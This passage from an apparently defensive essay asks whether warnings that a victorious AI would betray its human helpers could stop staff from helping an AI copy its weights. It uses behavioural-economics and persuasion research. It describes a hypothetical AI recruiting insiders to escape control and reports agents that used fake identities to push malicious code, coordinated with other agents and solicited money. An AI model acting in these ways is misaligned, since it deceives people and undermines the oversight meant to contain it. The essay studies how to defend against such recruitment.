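Archer and colleagues also ran a randomised trial. Of 5,028 people, 322 received no material. The rest either saw a factual poster or followed stories about trafficking in a graphic novel, a radio drama or a slideshow with sound. The researchers questioned people before and just after, and interviewed 76% of them again in 2015.

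The campaigns led people to see trafficking as a bigger problem in Nepal, but hardly changed how big a problem they thought it was in their own community. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' rating of the problem in Nepal rose from 79.9 to 86.6, and in the second round it was still 4.7 points higher than the researchers would have expected without the campaigns. The rating for their own community went from 10.3 to 10.6, which could easily have been chance.

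Questions about who was at risk of trafficking produced a similar contrast. The rating for people in the participant's own ward, a small local district, rose from 9.3 to 13.9. By the second round, the rating had also risen among people who had received no material, and the campaigns no longer made a detectable difference. The rating for men in general rose from 34.3 to 45.6, and the campaigns still had an effect of 7.8 points in the second round.

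Making the message more local may not fix this. In *An Issue of “Otherness”* (Boittin, Evans and colleagues, 2018), some participants received a note saying that the stories were based on true stories of people from their own village. The note didn't change how serious they thought the local problem was or how much danger they thought local people were in. A training film about an employee at "a company just like yours" might fail in the same way.

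In *The Unintended Consequences of Mass-Media Anti-Trafficking Campaigns*, Boittin says that the campaigns also sometimes made people blame victims more. In the survey data, blame rose for victims of labour trafficking and fell for victims of sex trafficking. Someone who thinks the victims were careless can more easily believe that his own caution will protect him. A story about a greedy fool who trusted an AI could likewise reassure a technician who considers himself neither greedy nor foolish.

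People did act on what they had learned, but as citizens. Archer and colleagues found that the material made participants more likely to post a card urging the government to do more, even though the nearest post office was about two hours' walk away on average. Similarly, an employee who can't imagine an AI cheating him might still report its offer because he is worried about everyone else.

Posting a card is different from turning down a risky job, and the evidence on migration itself is discouraging. The research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (2025) describes a randomised study in Nigeria, by Scacco and colleagues, of warnings about a particularly dangerous overland route. Testimony from returned migrants and face-to-face messages made people more aware of the risks, but had limited effect on their behaviour unless they also had a credible chance of earning a living at home.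 The organisation's earlier review, *Human Trafficking Prevention* (2024), also concluded that campaigns may improve knowledge but do little to reduce unsafe migration.

So knowledge, perceived risk and behaviour don't reliably change together. Self-deception is one possible reason, but a man with no work at home may also understand the danger and still think the journey worth it. *Why Awareness Alone Cannot Prevent Human Trafficking*, by the same organisation, argues that telling people about a risk is little use if they lack the means to avoid it. The technician can avoid it by deleting a message, and he would still have his job, so in that respect he should be easier to deter than a migrant. But the AI is offering him far more than a wage, which could make him harder to deter.

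### How people keep a pleasant belief

Once the technician starts to picture the house, he has a reason to want the AI to be honest. He may then form a motivated belief that it is, which he holds partly because it is pleasant or convenient and defends against contrary evidence.

Someone warned that an AI would betray him might stop believing it because he forgets the warning. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) gave people good or bad feedback and tracked their beliefs afterwards. Good feedback had a lasting effect on beliefs, while the effect of bad feedback faded. Zimmermann also found signs that people did not remember the two kinds of feedback equally well. Rewarding people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias.

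If the warning fades in the same way, a technician who found it convincing at a training session in January may have returned to his old opinion by the time the AI contacts him in June. His employer would do better to repeat the warning at the moment of temptation, for example on the screen where staff change server access.

The technician has little immediate reason to judge the AI's honesty accurately, even though he is risking prison. He can enjoy expecting a fortune straight away, but he would suffer for misjudging the AI only after it has won, and nobody rewards him for getting the answer right before then.

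Other people's delusions can make denial more or less tempting. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents a mathematical model of people who feel pleasure or dread about the future and can choose how to interpret and remember public news about it. In this model, people become more realistic when they benefit from others' delusions, but are drawn into denial when those delusions are likely to harm them, because the expected harm makes the truth harder to face.

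An example with invented numbers shows how this could work among an AI's accomplices. Suppose an accomplice who faces the facts feels dread equal to three-tenths of the loss he expects. If he refuses to face them, he avoids the dread but loses 8 by missing his chance to confess early. When the others are facing the facts and dropping out, he expects to lose only 10, so his dread is 3 and he is better off facing the facts too. When the others keep helping, the AI is more likely to win and he expects to lose 50, so his dread would be 15 and he is better off in denial. His character and his evidence about the AI's honesty are the same in both cases.

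This is a theory, and it applies only if the helpers know about one another. If an AI kept them apart so that none could inform on the rest, they also couldn't reinforce each other's denial.

In the Nepal trial, some participants watched the slideshow alone, and others watched it in groups and then discussed it. Immediately afterwards, watching alone raised people's rating of the local problem by 2.8 points more than watching in a group did. The groups were better at recognising cases of trafficking among their own family and friends, but neither difference lasted.

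Local leaders seemed even less aware of victims than residents were. Boittin and colleagues found that only 13% of 160 ward leaders knew of a local victim. In half the wards, residents reported victims among their friends or family while the leader knew of none. The researchers suggest that leaders may benefit politically from seeming to run a safe community, and that victims may never have told them. Managers at an AI company could have similar reasons for believing that none of their staff would take a bribe.

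### A dislike of being cheated

People who think a danger doesn't apply to them can still be wary of trusting a stranger. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people treat trusting someone like any other bet. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *How to explain risky choices in trust games*, set out the payoffs. A player could keep $10 or hand it to a stranger, who would then have $30 and could either split it evenly, $15 each, or keep $22 and return $8. In a second game, chance decided between the good and bad outcomes. The researchers asked players for the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would take the risk.

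A player who cared only about his average winnings would take it whenever

15p + 8(1 − p) > 10,

where p is the chance of the even split. He would need p to be above 2/7, or about 29%, whether a person or a die made the choice. In fact, people demanded better odds when a person did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute this to the cost of betrayal itself, over and above the lost money.

In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) ran similar games in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and people were again generally less willing to take a risk on a person than on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the gap at 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

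A gap of that size could mean that the technician needs to be much surer of the AI's honesty. If the player who needed 29% demands between 39% and 49% instead, he is acting as though betrayal cost him an extra $1.14 to $2.72, which is 16% to 39% of the $7 difference between fair treatment and betrayal. Nobody has shown that the dislike of betrayal grows in proportion to the stakes. But if it did, a technician who gave the AI a 90% chance of winning would need to be between 16% and 30% sure of its honesty, instead of 2%.

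This gives the campaigner an honest substitute for the poorly supported claim that the AI would treat its helpers worse than bystanders. He doesn't have to predict extra cruelty, because the technician may hate the thought of an AI making a fool of him. But that thought has to occur to the technician first. The players were dealing with strangers and had little reason to expect special treatment, while the technician may have been talking for weeks to an AI that tells him he will get it.

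### When the partner is a machine

Betrayal by a machine might not hurt in the same way as betrayal by a person. In *Trust in humans and robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2019) had people play a trust game with either a human or a robot programmed to copy how humans had behaved in the same game. Participants invested similar amounts in both, but their social emotions differed between the two and depended partly on whether the outcome affected another person.

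Similar investments could mean that people dislike betrayal by a machine just as much. Or two effects may have cancelled out, with players investing more because they worried less about a robot cheating them, and less because they felt less desire to be generous to something that has no use for money. Separating these explanations would require asking people what odds they demand from a person, a machine and a die, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser did for the person and the die.

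Experience may make people less cautious with machines. In a game where players entrust coins to a partner, Wu et al. (2016) found that people cooperated with robots and humans at a similar rate but came to trust the robots more completely. This tendency would help an AI that kept its small promises for as long as it needed people.

There is also some evidence that a robot's promise increases trust only among people who see the robot as very similar to a human. A campaigner who describes the AI as a treacherous partner may strengthen people's dislike of being cheated, but he also encourages them to think of it as something that could be loyal. If he calls it a mere machine, people may give its promises less weight, but its betrayal may seem no more personal to them than losing a bet.

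None of these experiments used a modern conversational AI, which can talk privately with someone at length and adapt to them, so they can't show how much a person would trust such a system after months of friendly contact.

### "I am too useful to discard"

The technician can believe both the warning and the offer if he tells himself that the AI will discard people it doesn't need, but that it needs him. This is tempting because the campaigner told him the first part and the second is true for now. The AI contacted him because he can open doors that it can't.

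He overlooks that access to the server halls is very valuable to the AI while guards can still keep its copies inside, but worthless once it controls the building. Skills such as running a power station may stay useful for longer, but then the AI would be compensating him for future work, not rewarding his past help.

A helper also can't conclude from his usefulness that he is the exception. The AI has no reason to recruit people it can't use, so every recruit can make the same argument, including those it means to cheat. The Spaniards' allies in Mexico could have made it too, since they were extremely useful. Being told that he is irreplaceable is no better evidence, because an AI would have reason to say that to every helper.

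Judging by Nepal, more stories about victims, even local ones, would not weaken this belief. A campaigner could instead ask the technician, "After it has won, what will you be able to do for it that it can't do without you?" If he can't find an answer in his own job, he loses his reason for thinking he is an exception, without having to accept that he is as gullible as anyone else.

The technician also needs to know how to act on the warning. The Nepal study compared stories that focused on danger with stories in which people asked questions, checked offers or escaped. The second kind was generally more effective, although the difference in people's view of the national problem was only 1.2 points. For the technician, the equivalent would be a story about someone who receives an offer from an AI, asks what would make the AI keep its promise, and reports the offer.

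An employer could test whether such a message had changed what staff expect would happen to them. Before and after the training, it could ask a random half of the staff how likely a victorious AI would be to reward "a technician who helped it", and ask the other half the same question about "you, if you helped it". If only the first estimate fell, the staff would have learned something about AIs but would be no less likely to accept an offer from one.

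## Does the warning matter to someone who is paid now?

The AI could avoid arguments about its honesty by paying the technician on the day he helps. In the earlier model, doubt about a later reward stops mattering once the upfront payment covers the punishment he expects. The amount needed depends partly on how much weight he gives the future, and people often give it less weight when they have to decide than they had planned to.

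### Money today, trouble next month

Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, can make someone accept an offer he earlier decided to refuse. Suppose the AI offers to pay the technician $10,000 on the day he does a job, and he expects the job to cost him $15,000 in fines and lost wages a month later. Suppose also that anything in the future counts half as much to him as the same thing today.

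On 1 May, he considers whether he would do the job on 1 June. Both the payment and the loss are still in the future, so he halves both, compares $5,000 with $7,500 and decides to refuse. On 1 June the payment is immediate, so he counts it in full but still halves the loss. He compares $10,000 with $7,500 and accepts, although he has learned nothing new about the AI.

The same idea fits into the formula for the break-even belief, k*. Let β be the weight he gives to anything that isn't immediate, so β is 0.5 in the example. It shrinks the reward, the harm from betrayal and the punishment, but not the upfront payment, and the formula becomes

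k* = [(1 − q)F + qB − s/β] / [q(V + B)].

With β at 0.5, a dollar paid now counts as much to the technician as two dollars paid later. At even odds, with an expected punishment of 20 and no extra harm from betrayal, an upfront payment of 5 is therefore enough to make the technician indifferent to whether the AI keeps its word, compared with 10 without present bias.

If the AI pays nothing upfront, β drops out and the warning works as well on a present-biased person as on anyone else. Immediate discomfort also counts double for a present-biased person relative to the later prize, so a technician who dreads lying to a colleague tonight has a stronger reason to refuse than the size of the prize would suggest.

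### Patience at 13 and convictions by 31

In 1966, 13-year-olds at nearly every school in the Stockholm area were asked whether they would rather have 900 kronor (about $140) now or 9,000 kronor in five years, in 2013 prices. *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior* (Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2014) matched the answers of 6,749 boys to their criminal convictions between the ages of 15 and 31.

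Waiting would have earned the children about 58% a year, but 13% of them preferred the smaller, immediate sum, and about half of those were certain of their preference. Boys who were certain they would wait were 9.3 percentage points less likely to get a conviction than boys who were certain they would take the money now, after adjusting for their parents' income and education and their own reasoning ability. The researchers call this a gap of 32% because 29.1% of all the boys had a conviction. The gap would be a smaller percentage of the most impatient boys' conviction rate, which was above average.

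Boys who would "probably" take the money now did no worse than the patient ones, so only the most impatient group had worse outcomes. The published version of the study, *Time discounting and criminal behavior* (2016), describes the link between impatience and crime as about a third as strong as the link between intelligence and crime.

The study can't show that present bias was responsible, because a single question can't separate it from steady impatience, which discounts each further year of waiting at the same rate. The difference matters to the AI because someone who steadily discounts at 58% a year values a house in five years at about a tenth of its price, so a distant prize would hardly tempt him, while cash might. A boy could also have chosen the 900 kronor because he doubted that anyone would still pay him in five years. If so, his answer showed the kind of distrust that the warning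 is meant to create.

It is less clear how much likely offenders respond to distant penalties. Åkerlund and colleagues cite research by Lee and McCrary in Florida, where punishments become much harsher at 18 but offending falls only a little. This could be because offenders heavily discount the future or because they don't expect to get caught. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (2016) used differences in sentence length caused by a mass pardon in Italy, and its results fit the view that impatience encourages crime. *Value preference in forensic population*, a systematic review of research on offenders, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It found two studies that followed people over time, with conflicting results. In one, which followed 213 men on parole for an average of 14 months, impatience didn't predict new crimes. The other tracked the convictions of 411 men from age 18 to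 56 and found that impatience did predict crime.

It may also be possible to make people less impatient. The same review describes an old prison study in which inmates became more willing to wait after seeing someone else choose a delayed reward, and the effect lasted up to a month. *Episodic Future Thinking about the Ideal Self Induces Lower Discounting* reports that imagining one's ideal future self reduced both impatience and cheating. An employer could try something similar in staff training, though cheating in an experiment is very different from taking a bribe from an AI.

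### Joining a scheme that is bound to collapse

Someone can accept that a promise will eventually fail and still hope to collect before it does. Sergei Mavrodi's MMM, a Russian scheme that paid earlier investors with later investors' money, collapsed in 1994 and wiped out many people's savings. When he relaunched it in 2011, he openly called it a pyramid scheme, and people joined anyway.

Ryzhova and Kashapova studied participants in Finiko, a later Russian scheme, and conclude that they can hardly be considered innocent victims. Some investors do make a profit. In *Lessons from a Bubble Burst*, Hofstetter and Rosas (2026) examined the records of nearly 250,000 investors in two Colombian schemes that the government closed in 2008. People with more education or household wealth were more likely to invest, but also more likely to make a profit.

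A helper whom the AI pays after each job resembles an early investor, because he can stop and keep what he has received. The technician waiting for his house can't collect any of what he was promised before the AI wins.

Two experiments tested whether information keeps people out of pyramid schemes. *Decision-making and vulnerability in a pyramid scheme fraud* (Bosley, 2019) describes one of them, which Bosley ran with Bellemare and two students at the 2017 Minnesota State Fair. They offered 452 visitors a chance to invest in a pyramid scheme and reminded some to think about the odds of winning or losing. The reminder may have reduced investment, but only among people with a college education or high cognitive ability. An effect found only in some groups is more likely to be a fluke than one found in the whole sample.

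Doğan, Kalayci and Man (2024), in *Pyramid Schemes*, treated that reminder as ineffective and tried giving people more help. They gave online participants $4 each to keep or invest. Investors whom the computer drew into the pyramid got a random position and received $2 for each recruit directly below them, $1 for each at the next level down, and so on. On average, an investor would lose money. Only people who passed a quiz on the rules could continue. Even so, 58% of those who got no further help invested.

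The researchers gave other groups different kinds of help before they chose:

| Help before choosing | Share who invested |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| One worked example of a pyramid and its payouts | 55.4% |
| Practice with a pyramid of eight people | 62.5% |
| A chart of how much investors typically earn | about 45% |
| Calculating the payouts at the bottom of the full pyramid | about 38% |

The first two kinds of help made no detectable difference, but the other two did. People seem to have understood the rules without working out what the rules meant for them. A taste for gambling doesn't explain much of the investing either. The researchers offered some participants a lottery with roughly the same odds as the scheme, based on each person's own guess about how many others would invest, and only 22.9% took it.

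This suggests that the AI warning should state its conclusion rather than tell a story and hope that people infer it. It also supports asking the technician what he could still do for the AI after it had won, because that question, like the most successful exercise, starts at the end and works back. But the researchers could calculate the exact odds of their pyramid scheme, while nobody can calculate what a victorious AI would give its helpers. Even the most successful exercise left more than a third of people investing.

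### Working for AI agents

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs that require a physical presence. People post profiles with their skills and hourly rates, and agents or their owners advertise tasks.

Far more people signed up than the site had work for. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported early on that the site claimed more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the site's public listings on 20 February, when it claimed 539,000 workers. They found 303 jobs. Some were for hundreds of people, so there were 12,049 places altogether, or about one for every 45 workers. Semafor mentioned more than 11,000 job adverts, but that was probably a count of places too.

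Hardly any of the places were filled. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share at 0.8%, though another count in their paper implies about 2.4%. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, also earned nothing in two days of trying, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him even at $5 an hour, so he applied for jobs himself. When he hesitated over an offer of $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, the agent sent him ten messages in a day. He also took a taxi to collect flyers that weren't ready. Every task turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups.

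RentAHuman is still running and now claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, where it suggests hiring people to hold signs, compare designs or test products. It doesn't report how many jobs it has or how much workers have earned. Disappointing reports evidently didn't stop people from joining, but a profile takes almost no effort to create, and many who joined may never have heard about the unpaid work.

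RentAHuman says it holds payments in escrow, keeping the employer's money until the work is approved. Escrow could make an AI's promise of immediate payment credible, because a third party would already have the money. No third party could offer the same assurance for a reward due after an AI victory. But the employer decides whether to approve the work, and the researcher who followed the Instagram page had no protection because the employer had never formally hired him.

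Most of the tasks were harmless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper that warns about AI agents committing crimes through hired people, lists jobs such as taking photographs, tasting food and attending a meeting. The sign-ups therefore show that many people are willing to work for an AI, but not that they would betray anyone for it. Often the employer may have been a human. Only about a third of the jobs in February came through channels designed for software, and applicants couldn't easily tell which, because the site labelled the employer as human on 300 of the 303 listings.

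Between 35 and 51 of the 303 jobs looked abusive, depending on which of Mehta and Deshkumar's counts one uses. One offered $60 for help with one-time passwords, the codes that protect online accounts, and drew 79 applications. That job is closer to what a hostile AI might want, but an applicant could have imagined an innocent purpose, and applying is not the same as doing the job.

### Whom the warning can still deter

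The warning is most useful when an AI asks someone to do something large and risky now for a reward it can deliver only after it has won. The technician, for example, could lose his job and his freedom for copying the weights, so he would want a lot of money to do it without a later reward. A weak AI may not have that much, and a large sum arriving in his bank account could expose them both. If the warning makes him insist on being paid upfront, he becomes harder to recruit even though he is still willing to help. The warning may be less effective against a promise to spare his life, which the AI can't fulfill in advance but which may tempt him even if he thinks it is almost certainly false.

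Deterring people who want only the next payment takes something other than the warning, and it has to act quickly. Suppose the technician gets 10 upfront, expects nothing later, gives the AI a 90% chance of winning and counts anything in the future at half its value. A punishment that comes only if humans win would have to be worth more than 200 to outweigh the cash, because he sees a one-in-ten chance of it happening and then halves its value for being in the future. If he were certain to lose his job and the money that same day, whoever later won, a loss of just over 10 would be enough. Longer prison sentences can't easily make the distant punishment large enough, but daily checks of who has copied what might deter him by catching him quickly.

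An employer can also use delay. If staff have to request sensitive access a week ahead, and the AI pays only when the job is done, the technician has to decide while both the money and the trouble are still in the future, as they were when he refused in the first example. The AI could pay him as soon as he made the request, but it would then be paying before it got anything in return.

Small tasks are harder to police, since each may look innocent and the worker may not know whom he is helping. In a theoretical model by Leong and Chiba, a present-biased person may turn down one crime to help himself resist later ones, which suggests that the first small job matters more than its pay would indicate. Relying on detection could backfire, because in the same model a higher chance of arrest can lead people who are both forgetful and present-biased to commit more crimes.

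Hiring sites could stop some bad jobs before anyone applies. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that looked for things such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation elsewhere. Together the rules caught 51 abusive jobs and wrongly flagged one harmless job. They would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after classifying these jobs and because an AI could reword its adverts to avoid them. But unlike the warning, screening doesn't depend on the worker caring what happens after he gets paid.

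## Could the AI talk people out of the warning?

Unlike a poster, the AI can respond to the technician's doubts. If he objects that nobody could force it to reward him, it can reply at once, at length and as often as he likes. So the warning has to convince him in a training session and remain convincing when the AI tries to recruit him.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

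The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. Some were ordinary members of the public, but others had come through a four-round persuasion contest with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

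| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Extra points for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them didn't clearly make the debaters more persuasive. But when the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than the coached debaters.

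The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People were also very poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. The technician could therefore face dozens of reasons to trust the AI, most of which he couldn't check, and the false ones might persuade him as much as the true ones.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

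None of the experiments tested whether an AI could persuade people to act against their own safety. Risking prison to help a hostile machine is very different from giving up a pound for children, and someone who is easily persuaded about housing policy may be harder to persuade when his freedom is at stake. But the experiments could also understate the danger, because they measured short conversations between strangers, whereas the AI may have months to win the technician's confidence.

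When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading doesn't help much if the technician only needs to stay convinced for the afternoon he copies the weights. It does give his employer another reason to make staff request sensitive access in advance, although nobody measured how much of the effect remained after a week.

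### Why a bare promise works

The AI may not need dozens of arguments, because people often trust promises that require no sacrifice to make. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested this with pairs of players at a Californian university. The first player could end the game, leaving each with $5, or trust the second player. The second could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six. A second player who cares only about money would take the $14, so a first player who expects this should end the game, whatever the second has promised.

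In some groups, the second player could send a written message beforehand. Without messages, 56% of first players trusted their partner and 44% of second players chose to roll. With messages, 74% trusted and 67% chose to roll. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which ending the game paid each player $7. Across both versions, 79% of first players who received a promise trusted their partner, compared with 37% of those who didn't.

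Trusting the promises was justified, since 79% of the second players who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. Some of that gap may exist because honest people were more willing to promise, but allowing messages also made second players as a group more likely to roll.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt. Let τ be how confident the second player thinks the first is that he will roll, and let γ be how strongly he feels guilt about letting someone down. He believes that the first player expects to receive 10τ dollars on average, so taking the $14 is worth 14 − 10γτ to him. He rolls if this is less than 10, which means

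γτ > 0.4.

A promise raises τ because the person who made it knows that his partner is now counting on him. Fear of what the experimenters might think doesn't seem to be why people keep their promises. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that a repeat of the experiment, designed to remove that fear, produced statistically indistinguishable results. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found evidence for a different motive, a preference for keeping promises for its own sake.

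Both explanations depend on the promiser's conscience. If γ is zero, being trusted will not make the second player roll unless he values his word in some other way. It is uncertain whether a victorious AI would have a γ above zero or value its word at all. The technician has learned to believe promises by dealing with people, whose consciences make this a sensible habit. The AI can benefit from that habit even if it has no conscience.

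Players who had received a promise guessed on average that 64% of second players would roll, compared with 51% among players who had not received one. A rise of 13 percentage points would be more than enough to tempt a technician who already expects the AI to win.

### Does it help to know what the AI is doing?

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to do very little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some people that an expert AI wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. The study took place in 2024 and used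 little-discussed policies, so it can't show how people would react to a personal offer from an AI today.

A newer experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), tested labels in live conversations between 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that was campaigning for a policy. The chatbot shifted opinion by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among people who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone in both groups already knew they were talking to a machine. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their opinions shifted by only 6.3 points.

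A warning may work even if it doesn't describe a hostile AI's instructions, which the AI won't publish. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some people a short notice before they talked to an AI about politics. The notice explained that such systems can have motives beyond providing accurate information and may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the AI's effect on opinion by about 48%. Adding which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. An employer could write a similar notice without knowing anything about the AI that might approach its staff.

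This is the most encouraging evidence for the campaigner, but it comes from a preprint that measured opinions immediately after the conversation. The technician also differs from these participants in two ways that could make a notice less effective. He already knows the AI wants something from him, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that disclosing a motive adds little when it is obvious. He also hopes the AI is telling the truth, because he wants the house.

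Even with its influence halved, the AI might still persuade some technicians to help. Suppose the warning has left a technician 1% confident of being rewarded. With a reward of 100 and an expected punishment of 20, as in the earlier model, he would help only if he gave the AI more than a 95% chance of winning. If a long conversation raised his confidence to 11%, he would help at anything above 65%. If a notice beforehand halved that rise, his confidence would reach 6% and he would help above 77%. These figures are invented, and the experiments measured opinions about policies, not estimates of probability. But the example shows that a notice could stop a technician who gives the AI a 70% chance of winning but not one who gives it 90%.

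### How long the protection lasts

Psychologists have spent years testing a more thorough kind of preparation called inoculation. It warns people that someone will try to mislead them, shows them a weak example of the trick and explains what is wrong with it. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed people for about a month after this training.

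In one experiment, people read a message that prepared them for a misleading petition about whether scientists agree on the causes of climate change. Among people who saw the petition straight away, the message made a difference of 0.74 standard deviations to their view of the scientific consensus, a fairly large effect. The difference was 0.38 for people who saw it after eight days and 0.28 for those who saw it after 29 days. A game that taught six general tricks had a similar effect at first, but nine days later the researchers could no longer detect it reliably.

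Maertens and colleagues suggest that the written message lasted longer because it dealt with one specific claim, which is easier to remember than a set of techniques. That is encouraging for a warning about a single promise. How much people remembered was also the best predictor of how well they resisted. In an experiment with a short video, the effect after 29 days was 0.23 with no reminder, 0.26 with a reminder that misinformation was dangerous, and 0.44 with a reminder of how to recognise the trick. The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap, but the results suggest that an employer should repeat the reason for distrusting the AI instead of just telling staff to be careful.

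Inoculation could also just make people suspicious of everything. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* and found that games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without that side effect. Researchers have not settled this, but it matters less here than for news. Someone who distrusts every newspaper will miss a lot of true stories, whereas a technician who distrusts every AI offering a fortune after a takeover is unlikely to reject an offer he should accept.

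### When the person doesn't know that an AI is asking

This preparation assumes the technician can recognise the situation he was warned about. An AI could prevent that by pretending to be a person, just as Russian handlers pretended to be Ukrainian officials. Its writing might not reveal that it is an AI. When Gallegos and colleagues showed people an AI-written message without naming an author, 39% thought a human had written it and only 31% thought an AI had.

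In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents had done something similar during a test of their hacking abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent used fake online identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions had caused real harm.

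The agent was trying to complete its task, not to seize power. The conditions were unusual because AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards. Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in only 10 of 122 runs. AISI can't yet say whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

A warning that a victorious AI would not reward its helpers would have been no use to the maintainer. The maintainer needed to judge whether the code was safe, and could do that without knowing who had sent it. The technician can similarly protect himself by asking whether anyone should be copying the weights, whoever the request appears to come from. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

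An AI can also admit what it is and avoid the subject of rewards. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that self-declared AI agents sent to the news site Futurism in six weeks, asking for money. One agent was trying to earn its first $20 and described finding work as a matter of survival. Its profile picture looked like a child. The sums were trivial and the emails may have fooled nobody, but the warning does little to counter an appeal to pity.

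### A rule that doesn't require winning the argument

The campaigner's best reply is that the technician can apply a simple rule instead of out-arguing the AI: nobody can enforce a promise about what happens after the takeover. The AI might send him 40 reasons to believe in its good character, including a perfect record of small payments, but under this rule a reason matters only if it identifies someone who could make the AI keep its promise after it has won. He can dismiss the rest without checking whether they are true, so the AI loses much of the advantage of being able to write so much.

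The AI could agree with the rule and say it intends to reward the technician anyway, which may be enough if he expects it to win. The rule therefore has to cover what he does as well as what he believes. If he has already decided to report any such offer before replying, the AI has no chance to raise his hopes. None of these experiments measured that benefit, because they required participants to talk to the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people outside an experiment could ignore a chatbot or leave sooner.

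He could also ask another AI to examine the offer. It could check the recruiter's claims as quickly as the recruiter made them, which no colleague could do. Researchers are already working on such tools. *AI Watchdog* (2026) presents software agents for detecting manipulation in conversations with AI and defending people against it, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics.

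But the technician would need to know that the second AI wasn't on the recruiter's side. In the AISI tests, one agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same task, and later agents used what it had left for them. A copy of the recruiter would be a poor adviser, and a simpler system from another company would probably be safer. The technician also has to want a second opinion, and he may prefer not to ask if he has already started to imagine the house. An employer could get round this with a tool that automatically checks messages on company systems, although it wouldn't cover an offer sent to his own phone.

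## What could the warning make worse, and how should it be worded?

The warning could do harm even if it is true and memorable. It could make helping an AI seem common or make the AI seem certain to win. It would also end up in the text that developers use to train later AIs, and it could undermine attempts to make honest deals with them. Careful wording can reduce each of these risks, although the evidence for some of them is thin.

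### Making betrayal look normal

A campaigner who wants people to take the danger seriously would be making a mistake by announcing that many employees are already helping AIs. Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park made a similar mistake. According to a University of Helsinki blog, the park put up a sign telling visitors that it lost 14 tons of petrified wood a year to theft, "mostly a small piece at a time".

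The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, including Barrett, Rhoads and Winter, tested different sign wordings there. Isegoria's *Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood* describes how they left secretly marked pieces of wood beside the paths and varied the signs over five weekends. Some visitors read that many past visitors had taken wood, and others read a plea not to take any. The message about past visitors was the most likely to increase theft.

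Copying an AI's weights is much more serious than pocketing a stone on holiday, and someone who risks prison may care less about what other people do. But the technician has another reason to care how many people are helping the AI, because each accomplice improves its chances. If he hears that it has hundreds, he may decide that it is going to win.

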